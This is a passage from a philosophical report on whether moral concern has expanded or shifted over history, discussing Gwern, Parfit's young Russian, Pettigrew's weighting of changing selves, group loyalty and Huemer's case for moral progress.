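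### Wider in one direction and narrower in another

Kirkland et al. note that some people value outsiders more than animals and ecosystems, while others do the reverse. The image of a circle obscures this difference because it suggests that beings fall in a single order from near to far, and that this order is much the same for everyone.

Convergence Analysis lists more than twenty differences that might affect how much someone cares about a being. They include genetic relatedness, location, intelligence, innocence, rarity, beauty, whether people usually eat it, and time, which most pictures of the moral circle leave out. Concern often depends on how a person sees a being rather than what it is really like, so people who think a pig is stupid may care less about it than they would if they knew how intelligent it is.

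A low rating can also have several meanings. Someone may give a fish 1 point because she thinks it feels little, because she thinks its feelings matter less than a person's, or because she isn't sure it feels anything.

Suppose an agent rates how much she cares about others. At thirty she gives her dead grandparents 3, a foreigner 1 and a pig 1. At sixty she gives the grandparents 1, the foreigner 2 and the pig 2. Her circle would seem to have grown if researchers asked her only about the foreigner and the pig, and to have shrunk if they asked only about the grandparents.

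Real surveys have this problem. None of the 30 entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale is dead, unborn or supernatural, so the scale could not detect a loss of concern for any of them. Adding new entities can also change the results. In some of the earlier samples that Law and colleagues reanalysed, participants had rated artificial intelligence, such as supercomputers. Conservatives showed slightly more concern for these machines than liberals did, although liberals had larger moral circles overall.

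### Gods, ancestors and others who may have lost their place

Gwern argues that the range of beings people care about seems to expand only because people forget those they have stopped caring about. His possible examples include gods, sacred animals, fetuses, prisoners, ancestors and perhaps descendants.

To judge whether people care about fewer beings than before, one has to ask why they stopped doing things for some of them. They may no longer believe a being exists, think it no longer needs what they used to do for it, or care about it less. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis on the first possibility. Lewis argued that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and that nobody would call a man humane for not setting mousetraps in a house he believed had no mice.

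Gwern's most striking example is the gods, who once had a huge place in public life. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan, who complains that the city neglects his sacrifices, and the city puts this right. Loss of belief easily explains why atheists no longer sacrifice to Pan, but Gwern argues that atheists are a small minority in almost every country and that believers ignore their gods too. In Iceland, for example, builders may delay construction for the sake of elves, but they then go ahead.

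This reply has some force, but believers may have changed their minds about what their gods want. Much of the attention ancient people paid to gods may also not have been moral concern. Gwern himself describes sacrifices as bribes. Someone who gives Apollo an ox to keep the plague away is protecting her family, and would presumably stop if the plague came anyway. If so, most of the decline in attention to gods is not a narrowing of the moral circle.

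Sacred animals are a better case, because nobody doubts that snakes and cows exist. Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if the country gave up Hinduism. If people protect cows because they consider them sacred, the cows may lose that protection when the belief fades, even if people come to care more about animal suffering in general. This would be a change of dimension, from sacredness to suffering, in which sacred animals lose and other animals gain. Factory farming makes it harder to judge whether concern for animals has grown or shrunk overall, because people who have found cheaper ways to use animals may treat them worse without caring less about them.

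The moral status of infants and fetuses has gone back and forth. The Twelve Tables, an early Roman code of law, ordered fathers to kill deformed newborn sons. Imperial Rome later seems to have banned infanticide, but the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people broke this law without being punished. Early Christians banned infanticide but seem to have allowed abortion, which most churches now oppose. People who agree on all the biology still disagree about which feature gives a being moral standing, so Gwern isn't quite right to suggest that anyone who denies that a fetus is human sees only a change in the facts. Whether legal abortion narrows the range of beings people care about depends on which feature that is.

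No loss of belief could explain how people treat prisoners. Gwern quotes estimates that at least 50,000 men in American prisons wake up in solitary confinement every day, and that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. These figures show that concern for prisoners is low, but they don't show that it has fallen. Gwern also describes judicial torture coming and going several times in Europe and China, which looks more like a cycle than a decline.

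Ancestors are Gwern's strongest example. In 1379 William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, as saying that it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for its founder. Much of this change comes from a loss of belief, since presumably few of the fellows think Wykeham is in purgatory. But a person can keep a promise to the dead without believing in an afterlife, and Dawkins admits to a twinge of guilt. Gwern also points out that English common law prevents wills from operating forever, that few people can name their great-grandparents, and that people once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

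In a passage that Gwern takes from Francis Fukuyama, the historian Fustel de Coulanges explains that a dead Greek or Roman accepted offerings only from his own family. People therefore cared for their *own* ancestors, and this bound them to one line of descent. When they stopped tending their family tombs, they stopped including the dead among the beings they cared about, which counts as a narrowing of scope. The change also counts as a move away from group identity, because descent came to matter somewhat less to the living.

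Gwern cites low birth rates, public debt and the depletion of natural resources as evidence that people care less about their descendants than they used to, but he concedes that this evidence is shaky. Couples who have one child instead of five may care just as much about that child.

Gwern's examples show that the circle has not grown in every direction, but not that the losses match the gains. It is unclear how anyone could work that out, since they would have to weigh the loss of concern for ancestors against the abolition of slavery. Gwern ends by asking whether to call it an expanding circle or a shifting one, and "shifting" is the safer word for any period longer than a few centuries.

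### How much historical measurement is there?

Direct measurement of moral circles began too recently to test Lecky's claim. The Moral Expansiveness Scale dates from 2016, and in their 2018 article Crimston and colleagues repeated its short version over five weeks at most. Waytz and colleagues used representative American data from the World Values Survey for 1994 to 2014, but to test whether liberals and conservatives differed, not whether Americans as a whole had changed. Project Implicit's scores go back only to 2007, and they measure liking rather than moral concern.

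Written sources reach much further back, and researchers can count how often authors use words for family, nation or humanity. Waytz and colleagues cite a similar study of Twitter, in which Republicans wrote more about the nation and Democrats more about matters beyond it. Word counts from old books would mainly reflect the views of the few people who could write and get published. A word such as "humanity" can also become fashionable without any change in whom people help.

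Changes in law can be dated more firmly. They are good evidence that the legal standing of enslaved people, women and religious minorities has improved in many countries over the past few centuries, but the law may stay ahead of or behind what most people feel for a long time.

Some apparent gains may depend on circumstances. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern suspects this is because no traitor could now put the country at serious risk. Christian Welzel, a political scientist whom Waytz and colleagues quote, thinks people extend their solidarity beyond their own group when threats to their survival fade. Experiments support this on a small scale. Crimston and colleagues report that competition for scarce resources and reminders of death both make people more inclined to favour their own group or exclude outsiders. However, the Global Universalism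 Survey found that richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist. If Welzel is right, wealth alone does not seem to provide the security people need, and concern for outsiders that grew in safe times could shrink again in a war.

### What could take the place of membership?

If people stop using group membership to decide how much a being matters morally, they need to use some other feature, and philosophers have proposed several.

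| Feature | Whom it lets in | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Adults of every nation and creed, and any aliens who can reason | Infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and most animals |
| Sentience | Infants and every animal that can feel | Plants, forests, the dead and any fetus that cannot yet feel |
| Relationship to the agent | Family, friends, pets and perhaps ancestors | Strangers and wild animals |
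| Innocence | Anyone who has done no wrong | Murderers and other wrongdoers |

Immanuel Kant based the dignity of persons on their rational nature. Nationality and religion do not matter under this standard, but it does not easily explain why newborn babies count, since they reason less well than many animals. Some of its defenders answer that babies belong to a species whose adults can reason. This makes group membership matter again, because the baby now counts for what other members of its group can do.

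Jeremy Bentham thought animals mattered morally if they could suffer, even if they could not reason or talk. Singer continues this tradition by extending moral concern to everyone whose welfare our actions can affect, but no further. By this standard, babies and cows matter for the same reason, while forests matter only for the sake of the creatures that live in them or enjoy them.

A relationship differs from both because it depends on who the agent is. It is also not always a group identity, since two friends may have no group in common. If everyone chose whom to care about by relationship alone, a person with no friends or family would matter to no one.

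No single one of these features explains the ratings on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. On the short version, participants rated a person with a mental disability (2.21) slightly above a fellow American citizen (2.05), which they probably wouldn't have done if they were judging people by their ability to reason. Sentience makes little difference. On the full scale, the animals that the researchers classed as highly sentient scored only 0.14 points higher than the less sentient ones, and slightly lower than forests and coral reefs. Participants on the short version also rated an apple tree (1.08) above a murderer (0.71), even though a murderer can reason and suffer. Relationship explains why family members come first, and innocence explains why the murderer comes last. Most people seem to use several features at once and weigh them differently for different beings.

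People can also adjust their view of a feature to suit themselves. Crimston and colleagues report that seeing a mind in a being makes people more willing to grant it moral rights, but people about to eat meat are less willing to include animals in their moral circle. They may sincerely believe that they sort beings by their capacity to feel, but if they judge that a dog feels more than a pig mainly because they eat pigs, they are still sorting by species and using the capacity to feel as a justification.

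## Should an agent accept or resist a change in whom it cares about?

Most people weigh several features when they decide whom to put first, and some can foresee that they will weigh them differently later. A student who gives a tenth of her income to strangers in need may notice that her parents' friends did the same at her age and now save everything for their children. If she expects to change as they did, she can accept the change or try to prevent it while she still cares about strangers.

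### The young Russian and his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

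The older landowner has a good case. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Exceptions arise when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes begs for one. But the landowner is of sound mind, and he can say that he now understands what he is giving up better than he did as a student.

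The young man can say that he foresaw exactly this request and took precautions against it. He expected to stop caring just when he would profit from it, rather than to find a good argument against giving the land away.

Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse. On what he calls the Reductionist view of personal identity, being the same person over time consists only in connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections can weaken, so people can sensibly speak of a person's earlier and later selves. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, and he is no longer there to release her. She is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children.

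This defends the wife more than it defends the young man. Parfit says her refusal depends partly on what she believes and feels, since she loves the young man she married and not the cynical man who replaced him. He adds that no fixed criteria determine when a new self begins. A different wife might love the older man too, and see him as the same husband with a changed mind.

Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only themselves by a promise. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that either the older man is a different self, in which case the young man gave away somebody else's inheritance, or he is the same self and can release his wife from her promise. Beck points out that the wife has presumably changed over twenty years as well, so her promise may no longer bind her. Her husband has also kept many of his memories and projects, and she made her promise to the whole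 man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him".

One could reply that the older man is not consistent either. He claims the estate as the person who stood to inherit it, but disowns that person's signature. If he wants the benefits of being the young man, it seems fair that he accept the burdens. But this reply works only if the two are one person, and then the ordinary rule about releasing people from promises applies again.

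### Does losing one's ideals make one someone else?

There is evidence that people connect morality with identity, though the young man's claim that he would cease to exist sounds extreme. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked American adults to imagine a pill that changed only one thing about a person. Participants rated how much the person would change, from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different).

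| What the pill changes | Average rating, 103 participants judging themselves | Average rating, 266 participants judging themselves or someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong | 41 | 49 |
| Memories | 36 | 40 |
| Controversial moral beliefs, such as whether abortion is wrong | 35 | 41 |
| Preferences, such as a favourite colour | 28 | 33 |

Participants judged that even a new view about murder took a person no more than about halfway to being someone else. A change in whom one favours is probably more like a change in a controversial belief, since people disagree about how much to favour compatriots or co-religionists, and the study's controversial topics included undocumented immigration. If so, participants would presumably think it changed a person about as much as an altered memory does.

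In a third experiment, with 115 people, Heiphetz and colleagues found that the gap between shared and controversial beliefs was partly explained by how participants expected their relationships with people in their community to change, but not by how important the beliefs were to them. Someone considering whether to stop favouring her own people may likewise feel that she would no longer be herself because they would no longer welcome her at their weddings. She may reasonably take that loss into account, but it doesn't show that her new preferences would be worse.

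People also see more change when they disapprove of it. In *Who am I?*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) told 170 adults about people whose moral beliefs had changed. Some had once thought that an act such as stealing was wrong and now thought it was fine, while others had changed in the opposite direction. On a five-point scale, participants rated the amount of change at 3.57 when it was for the worse and 3.42 when it was for the better, a small but statistically clear difference. The researchers found no such difference among 27 children, but that group is too small to prove much.

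These findings give the young Russian little support. If people feel that a change would destroy who they are partly because they think the change is bad, that feeling is not a separate reason to resist it. A socialist sees losing his socialism as a kind of death, but someone who thought socialism was a youthful mistake would call the same change growing up. And if moral change did produce a new person, Beck's objection would be stronger, because the young man would have less right to decide for that person.

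### Giving each self a vote

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, tries to take into account both the self before the change and the self after it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he came to the problem after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He could not simply consult his values, because becoming a parent might change how much he valued being one.

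Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should decide as a group would, with her past, present and future selves as its members. Each self gives every outcome a number for how much she values it. The person multiplies each number by the weight she gives that self, where the weights add up to one, and chooses the option with the highest total. (If she is unsure what will happen, she also takes probabilities into account.)

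In one of his examples, the basis for the agent's concern changes from need to family. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and if he accepts, he can't change his mind. He would like to accept now, but he expects to want the money to go to his children when he retires. The table uses made-up values and gives the present Fernando a weight of 0.7.

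| | Value to Fernando now (weight 0.7) | Value to Fernando retired (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to charity | 8 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Money goes to his children | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

With these weights, he should accept the scheme. If he weighed both selves equally, the totals would be 4.5 for charity and 5.5 for his children, and he should keep his options open. The totals are equal when his present self has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

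Pettigrew thinks Fernando should probably accept. He follows Parfit in holding that people may give less weight to a later self with whom they share fewer memories, hopes and beliefs, and he thinks they may also give less weight to one whose values are further from their own. Without the second rule, a fanatical later self could determine the choice simply by caring more. If the retired Fernando valued the gift to his children at 20, the total for the children would be 7.4 and the scheme would lose. But if the weight given to the retired Fernando fell to 0.1 because his values were so extreme, charity would win again, by 7.3 to 3.8.

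Pettigrew argues that people can also owe something to their past selves, although many philosophers think it would be odd to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. He compares this to the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that wish some weight. Suppose a woman spent her twenties learning her grandparents' language because she wanted to serve her people, and now earns her living translating it, although she no longer favours them. On this view she ought to give some weight to that earlier wish, for example by doing some work for her people at a lower fee.

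### Objections to the weighted average

The verdict about Fernando depends on his weights, and Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory hardly constrains them. The weights must add up to one, and beyond that the theory offers only considerations that make some weights more reasonable than others. Someone who already knows what she wants to do can usually find weights that justify it.

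Burri also imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She would like to spend the money on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. If people should give more weight to the self whose values are closest to their present ones, Fernanda should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that her later values are morally better and therefore deserve more weight. Pettigrew's method allows this, but then the answer depends mostly on a judgement about which values are better.

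In Pettigrew's 2020 book, the retired Fernando wants portraits of himself and his pets. In the 2018 draft, he wanted to help his children. Most readers will probably find it easier to overrule a man who wants a portrait of his dog than a father who wants to help his daughter, even if the numbers are the same. This suggests that people judge such cases partly by whom the later self would favour.

The rule that gives less weight to selves with very different values has the same problem. It protects Fernando's present values from his selfish older self, but it would do the same for a bigot who would grow tolerant in old age. The more she would come to care about people she now despises, the less her later self would count.

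Another technical difficulty is that the numbers for different selves must be on the same scale, as temperatures must be before one can average them. It is hard to measure a young man's enthusiasm for charity in the same units as an old man's love for his children. Arif Ahmed, whom Pettigrew discusses, raises a different problem. Someone who gives less weight to later selves in the way Parfit suggests may reverse her preferences as time passes, and other people can exploit this. For example, she might pay a lawyer to lock her money into a charitable trust and, years later, pay another to get it out, which would leave her where she started except for the two fees. Pettigrew accepts that such a person is exploitable but denies that she is irrational. That seems fair, because two friends with different aims could lose money in the same way without either making a mistake.

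### Choices that change the chooser

The young Russian and Fernando expect to change whatever they do. In other cases, the agent's choice produces the change. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs and friends, and if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then value the police job at 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives a weight of α to her present self and 1 − α to her future self, the police job gets 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job gets 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

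An agent who considers working for her ethnic association, or for a political party, is in much the same position. After ten years among people who put the group first, she may do so too, and be very happy with her choice. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning. The agent might be just as glad if she took a job with an international charity and came to care about strangers instead. Since she would approve of either choice later, her approval does not favour one over the other. On his view, she should compare how much each later self would value the life she had chosen, and also consider what she values now.

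His method still counts the devoted party worker's later satisfaction in her favour, however she became devoted. So an organisation that is good at making recruits love it gives people a reason to join, which seems wrong if it wins that love by keeping recruits away from everyone who disagrees. The agent could avoid this by giving less weight to a self whose values formed in a bad way, but she would again need a standard from outside the method.

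### Working towards values one does not yet have

Aneri predicts how a job will change her, but other people set out to change themselves. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully hold or understand. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although she doesn't enjoy it much yet.

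Suppose our agent suspects that she should care more about people like Cy, and starts visiting the hospital every week. She can't honestly say she goes because she cares deeply about the patients, since she doesn't yet. She could say that she wants to feel less guilty, but that leaves out that she is trying to care more about them. Callard argues that such a person acts on a reason she knows is incomplete. She expects to understand it properly only when she has the value she is working towards, and she sees her present indifference as a shortcoming.

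This fits badly with the idea of a vote among selves. The aspiring agent regards her later self as better placed to judge, not as a rival whose wishes she must balance against her own. Pettigrew describes a similar character, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He could come to do so by spending time with his friend Gail. If Giang gave Gail's outlook less weight merely because it differs from his own, he would be ignoring what he wants to become.

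Aspiration gives an agent a good reason to accept the changes she is already working towards, but it doesn't determine which changes she should work towards. A young man who feels little for his country and joins a nationalist club in the hope of learning to love it seems to be in the same position as the woman at the hospital, since both could be wrong about what they will find.

### Being persuaded and getting used to something

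The young Russian's precautions seem sensible partly because he fears his ideals will fade. He would probably feel differently if he instead expected someone to convince him that a different arrangement would be better for the peasants.

A woman moves to a city where billionaires live near people who sleep in tents. At first the contrast makes her angry every day, but after five years she hardly notices it. She has got used to seeing the people in the tents. Nobody has given her an argument that inequality matters less than she thought, and she has learned nothing about these people that would justify caring less. If her concern for them has weakened along with her anger, this is moral drift.

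Only her feelings may have changed. If she is worried about her indifference, she presumably still values what she used to value. But feelings draw people's attention to those who need help, and a value that no longer affects what she notices or gives does the people in the tents little good. In practice, the question is whether she still helps them.

Parfit, by contrast, says that after he became convinced that personal identity was less deep than he had thought, he cared less about his own future and more about other people. He welcomed "this widening in my concern". An argument caused the change, and he could still explain it to someone who didn't share it. He allowed that the same view might disturb other people, so the argument won't necessarily affect everyone as it affected him.

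Many changes fall between these two. Pettigrew compares Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest, with Brenda, an atheist who finds God after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. He thinks Bill has kept his old values and is only tempted to act against them, while Brenda's have changed, so it makes sense for her to send for a priest. Someone who wants to help only her own people in the week after a terrorist attack may be like Bill. Someone who has lived among them for years and slowly come to love them may be like Brenda. But a sincere change can still lack a good basis, since looking at a statue gave Brenda no argument for believing in God.

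An agent can use this distinction when she decides how firmly to bind herself. She can't guard in advance against a particular good argument, and has no reason to want to, because an argument she already knew and found convincing would have changed her mind by now. But she can guard against habit. The young Russian could instead have asked his wife to promise that she would consent only if he gave her a reason that would have moved him as a young man, such as evidence that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. She would then refuse if he said only that he felt differently now.

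Such a promise would be hard to keep. People are good at finding arguments for what suits them, and a man who stands to keep a vast estate has a strong motive to find them. His wife should check whether the same arguments convince people who have nothing to gain. He might also have lost the ability to appreciate reasons that once moved him, or become able to appreciate new ones, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

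### Is membership of a group an arbitrary reason?

Burri's example of Fernanda suggests that it also matters whom the agent would stop favouring. If membership of a group is no reason to put anyone first, an agent who expects to stop favouring her own people has nothing to protect, and one who expects to start favouring them has a reason to resist. The argument that membership is arbitrary combines ideas from Henry Sidgwick, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer:

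1. If Ana and Cy need the same help equally badly, the agent may put Ana first only if some difference between them gives her a reason to.
2. She must be able to state that reason as a general principle, without using anyone's name or the name of any particular group.
3. The difference must matter from an impartial point of view, which anyone could take up, whatever group they belonged to.
4. From that point of view, what matters is how much people would gain or lose, and not which group they belong to.
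5. Therefore Ana's membership of the agent's group does not, by itself, give the agent a reason to put her first.

The ban on names is Hare's test. The principle "everyone should help their own people first" passes because it names no particular group, so a nationalist who wants foreigners to be nationalists too can accept the ban.

The answer rests mostly on the demand for an impartial point of view. Parfit reports that Sidgwick recognised one ultimate moral principle, Impartial Benevolence, which tells everyone to aim for the greatest sum of happiness minus misery, no matter who has the happiness. Singer argues that people who defend their conduct to others must offer reasons that others could accept, so they can't claim that their own interests count for more merely because they are theirs. He thinks the same reasoning applies to the interests of one's tribe, nation or species.

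Sidgwick thought it as rational for a person to aim for the best life for herself as to act morally, and he found no way to settle conflicts between the two. An agent could therefore accept the argument and still deny that she must act on it. But this gives little support to group loyalty, because self-interest would give her reason to help Ana only as far as doing so was good for the agent herself.

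People who accept the argument can also allow a good deal of favouritism in practice, provided it leads to better results. Children generally do better when their own parents look after them, and a government may know its own citizens' needs better than it knows anyone else's. But this justification gives the agent no reason to put Ana first if Cy has nobody else to look after him.

### Relationships, race and being human

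An obvious reply to the argument is that not every reason needs a further justification. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, makes this reply to Parfit, who had asked defenders of self-interest to explain why one kind of relation should matter when others do not. Adams points out that Parfit himself treats pain as important and the smell of eucalyptus as unimportant without arguing for the difference. Adams was writing about self-interest, a theory he did not find plausible himself, rather than about groups. But a loyal Chewa could similarly say that it matters to her whether someone is Chewa and not whether they were born on a Tuesday, and that explanations have to stop somewhere. A racist could say this too, however, so if the reply works at all, it defends every kind of group preference.

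Bernard Williams gives a narrower defence in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denies that people must justify their concerns from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks there is no such point of view. Humans can put other humans first because they are human, without showing that humanity has special cosmic importance. He imagines powerful, well-meaning aliens who conclude, perhaps correctly by their own standards, that the universe would be better without us. Someone who sided with the aliens because their calculation was impartial would seem to have misunderstood her own position.

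Williams did not want to defend racism in this way. He observed that racists seldom offer "he is white" as a complete reason. They usually add false claims about intelligence or honesty as rationalisations, whereas "she is a human being" needs no support. This is a good reply to most racists, but not to the intrinsic racists Appiah describes, who prefer people of their own race whatever their qualities. To rule out their preference, Williams needs a further account of why humanity deserves loyalty and race does not.

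Other philosophers start from relationships. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship with someone for its own sake partly means seeing that person's needs as giving you reasons you would not otherwise have. A woman who cared about her brother's illness no more than a stranger's would not be valuing him as a brother. So if people may value relationships for their own sake, they must have some reasons to favour particular people. Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) similarly explains love as a response to a relationship with a history, not to the beloved's good qualities, which a stranger might also have.

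This view allows favouritism for reasons other than gains and losses, but not on a mere whim. Even outsiders can understand why a shared childhood or thirty years of friendship should make a difference. The view doesn't support everything that people call loyalty, though, since two strangers of the same race may never have done anything together.

Nations are harder to classify because most compatriots never meet, yet they pay for each other's schools and live under laws they make together. Scheffler counts membership of a group as a kind of relationship, as long as the members have good reason to value it. Parfit observes that most people believe a nation's existence consists only in its citizens living together on its territory and acting together in certain ways. If so, what compatriots owe one another should depend on what they do together, and a recent immigrant who pays taxes would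 have a stronger claim than a distant descendant of emigrants who has never visited.

The table summarises how far each reply goes, with the argument from Adams extended to groups.

| What the reply relies on | Friends and family | Compatriots | People of one's own race | Humans before animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some relations matter without further explanation | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
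| Being human is reason enough for humans | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not protected | Protected |
| Relationships that people have reason to value | Protected | Protected if their shared institutions are worth valuing | Protected only if something besides race connects them | Not by itself |
| A personal history together | Protected | Only those one knows | Only those one knows | Not by itself |

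Shared race can be a proxy for a relationship without being one. Members of a persecuted minority may have hidden each other's children or gone to prison for one another, and those who benefited have good reason to be loyal. That reason comes from what these people did and suffered together, so it extends to an outsider who joined them but not to a member of the minority who informed on them.

Whether the agent should resist turning from Ana to Cy therefore depends on her relationship to Ana. If they share only an ethnicity, the agent has little reason to keep her preference, unless she thinks shared ethnicity is a reason that needs no defence. If Ana is also a friend who nursed the agent through an illness, the agent has a reason to keep helping her, which Cy's need may outweigh but does not cancel. Turning from Ana to Bo because he agrees with the agent is no more impartial than favouring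 Ana for her ethnicity, and if the agent and Bo have never met, they have no relationship to value either.

The middle-aged landowner can also appeal to relationships if he wants to keep the estate for his children. His younger self would answer that the family has a relationship with the peasants too, since they have presumably worked the estate for generations, and that the family owes them something.

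## Are such changes moral progress or moral drift?

The young Russian's wife can keep the document in force until her husband gives her a good reason to revoke it. Nobody is in her position when a whole society changes over several generations. Most of the people who changed are dead, few wrote down their reasons, and the people who now judge the result grew up with it.

In this report, "moral drift" has so far meant change that better reasons or information do not explain. Other writers use the term differently, and some of their disagreements about history come from these differences in meaning.

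### What people mean by drift

"Drift" can mean undirected change. In genetics, drift is random change in a population without selection, and morals could change in the same way. Suppose chance decides which families in a village prosper, and other families copy whatever the prosperous ones do. The villagers might put kin first in one generation, fellow believers in the next, and kin again in the one after that. Someone could perhaps explain each change, but the series would have no overall direction.

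Drift can also mean a change that the earlier agent would not endorse. The young Russian fears this kind, which may have a clear direction. Barnett (2020), in the forum post *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, claims that people from any earlier century would hate what we value now. But their verdict would depend on how much they got to learn first. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation about this between the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson lists things that would upset people from the ancient world, such as our neglect of their gods, family lines and elders. Mowshowitz expects that they would get over the shock and, on reflection, accept most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Both could be right, because a Roman might be appalled to hear that his descendants will abandon the family tomb, but mind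 much less once he no longer believes that the dead need food.

Hanson uses "cultural drift" in a different sense, to mean that norms lose their usefulness but survive anyway. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that norms stay useful only if cultures differ enough, and compete hard enough, to keep up with the pace of change. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that took up harmful customs. Today the world's elites share a single culture, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures rarely die. Hanson concludes that norms can now drift in this way if individuals find them hard to change on their own. His main example is falling fertility. He doesn't have this worry about technology and business practices, because individuals can easily vary them.

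Some of this drift is random, but Hanson thinks some of it is predictable. In his view, farming societies trained people out of their natural inclinations, and rich societies let them slip back towards the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and self-control. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that "drift" is the right word for a change with a direction. In another comment there, a reader suggests that most of what worries Hanson is a shift from irrational norms to rational ones.

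A norm can harm a group's survival without being wrong. Suppose a small group in a dry country decides, after long and honest argument, that it must share its grain with any starving stranger, and dies out in the next drought. The group changed its norm for good reasons, and earlier generations might have endorsed the change, but Hanson would call it maladaptive. Some people don't care whether a norm is adaptive. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so they can't achieve anything else in the long run either.

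He points out that insular religious groups such as the Amish double in number about every twenty years. A group of 300,000 that kept growing at this rate for 300 years would number almost ten billion. If such groups also distinguish sharply between members and outsiders, group identity could become more important again without anyone having argued for it.

### Huemer's case for progress

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have improved and that humanity has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. He is a moral realist, which means he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence.

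Huemer's evidence is historical. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal everywhere. He gives three reasons why the changes do not look random: those on different issues fit together in one outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society.

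In Huemer's explanation, people's moral beliefs come largely from their genes, emotions and culture, but some people are slightly less biased than others and notice an error that their neighbours miss. These reformers do not need to see the whole truth, and they rarely get far ahead of their time. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers often succeed because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. Their success lets the next generation go further. Once people had accepted Locke's toleration, they could see that it should include atheists.

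Group loyalty is one of the biases Huemer discusses. Groups that taught their members to put the group first tended to survive at the expense of groups that did not, so the belief that one's group comes first would be common whether or not it was true. He thinks this bias is weakening. Many people still believe they should help the poor of their own country before the poor elsewhere, but few now think it is glorious to invade other countries and enslave their people.

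When many societies come to share a moral view, their agreement is good evidence for it only if they reached it separately. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a character in a dialogue points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, which is little evidence that ties are the objectively correct fashion. The custom spread through contact between societies, and liberal values may have spread in the same way.

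Huemer considers an economic explanation, that industrial economies had less use for slaves. He replies that this would not explain why women gained the vote or why people stopped seeing war as glorious, and that it would be a great coincidence if separate causes had pushed so many issues in the same direction. This is a good reply to explanations that rely on separate causes, but not to one that proposes a single cause with many effects, such as the wealth and power of a few countries whose values others then adopted. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits moral realism less well than moral antirealism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people think.

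Some influential reformers have also lost. Campaigners against alcohol persuaded the United States to ban it in 1920, but the country lifted the ban in 1933. Barnett says that prohibitionists and the communists of the early twentieth century probably thought everyone would share their views by now. If Huemer wants to explain the reformers' victories by their better judgement, he needs a way to recognise good judgement that doesn't depend on who won.

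Even if he is right, he explains only part of what has happened to group preferences. A growing belief in human equality would widen people's concern and make them less partial, but it would not explain why Americans favour supporters of their own party so strongly.

### Inclusion as a luxury good

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, also think that morality has become more inclusive, but they explain this by the conditions in which people grow up. They begin with the example of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it in safe water would be wasteful.

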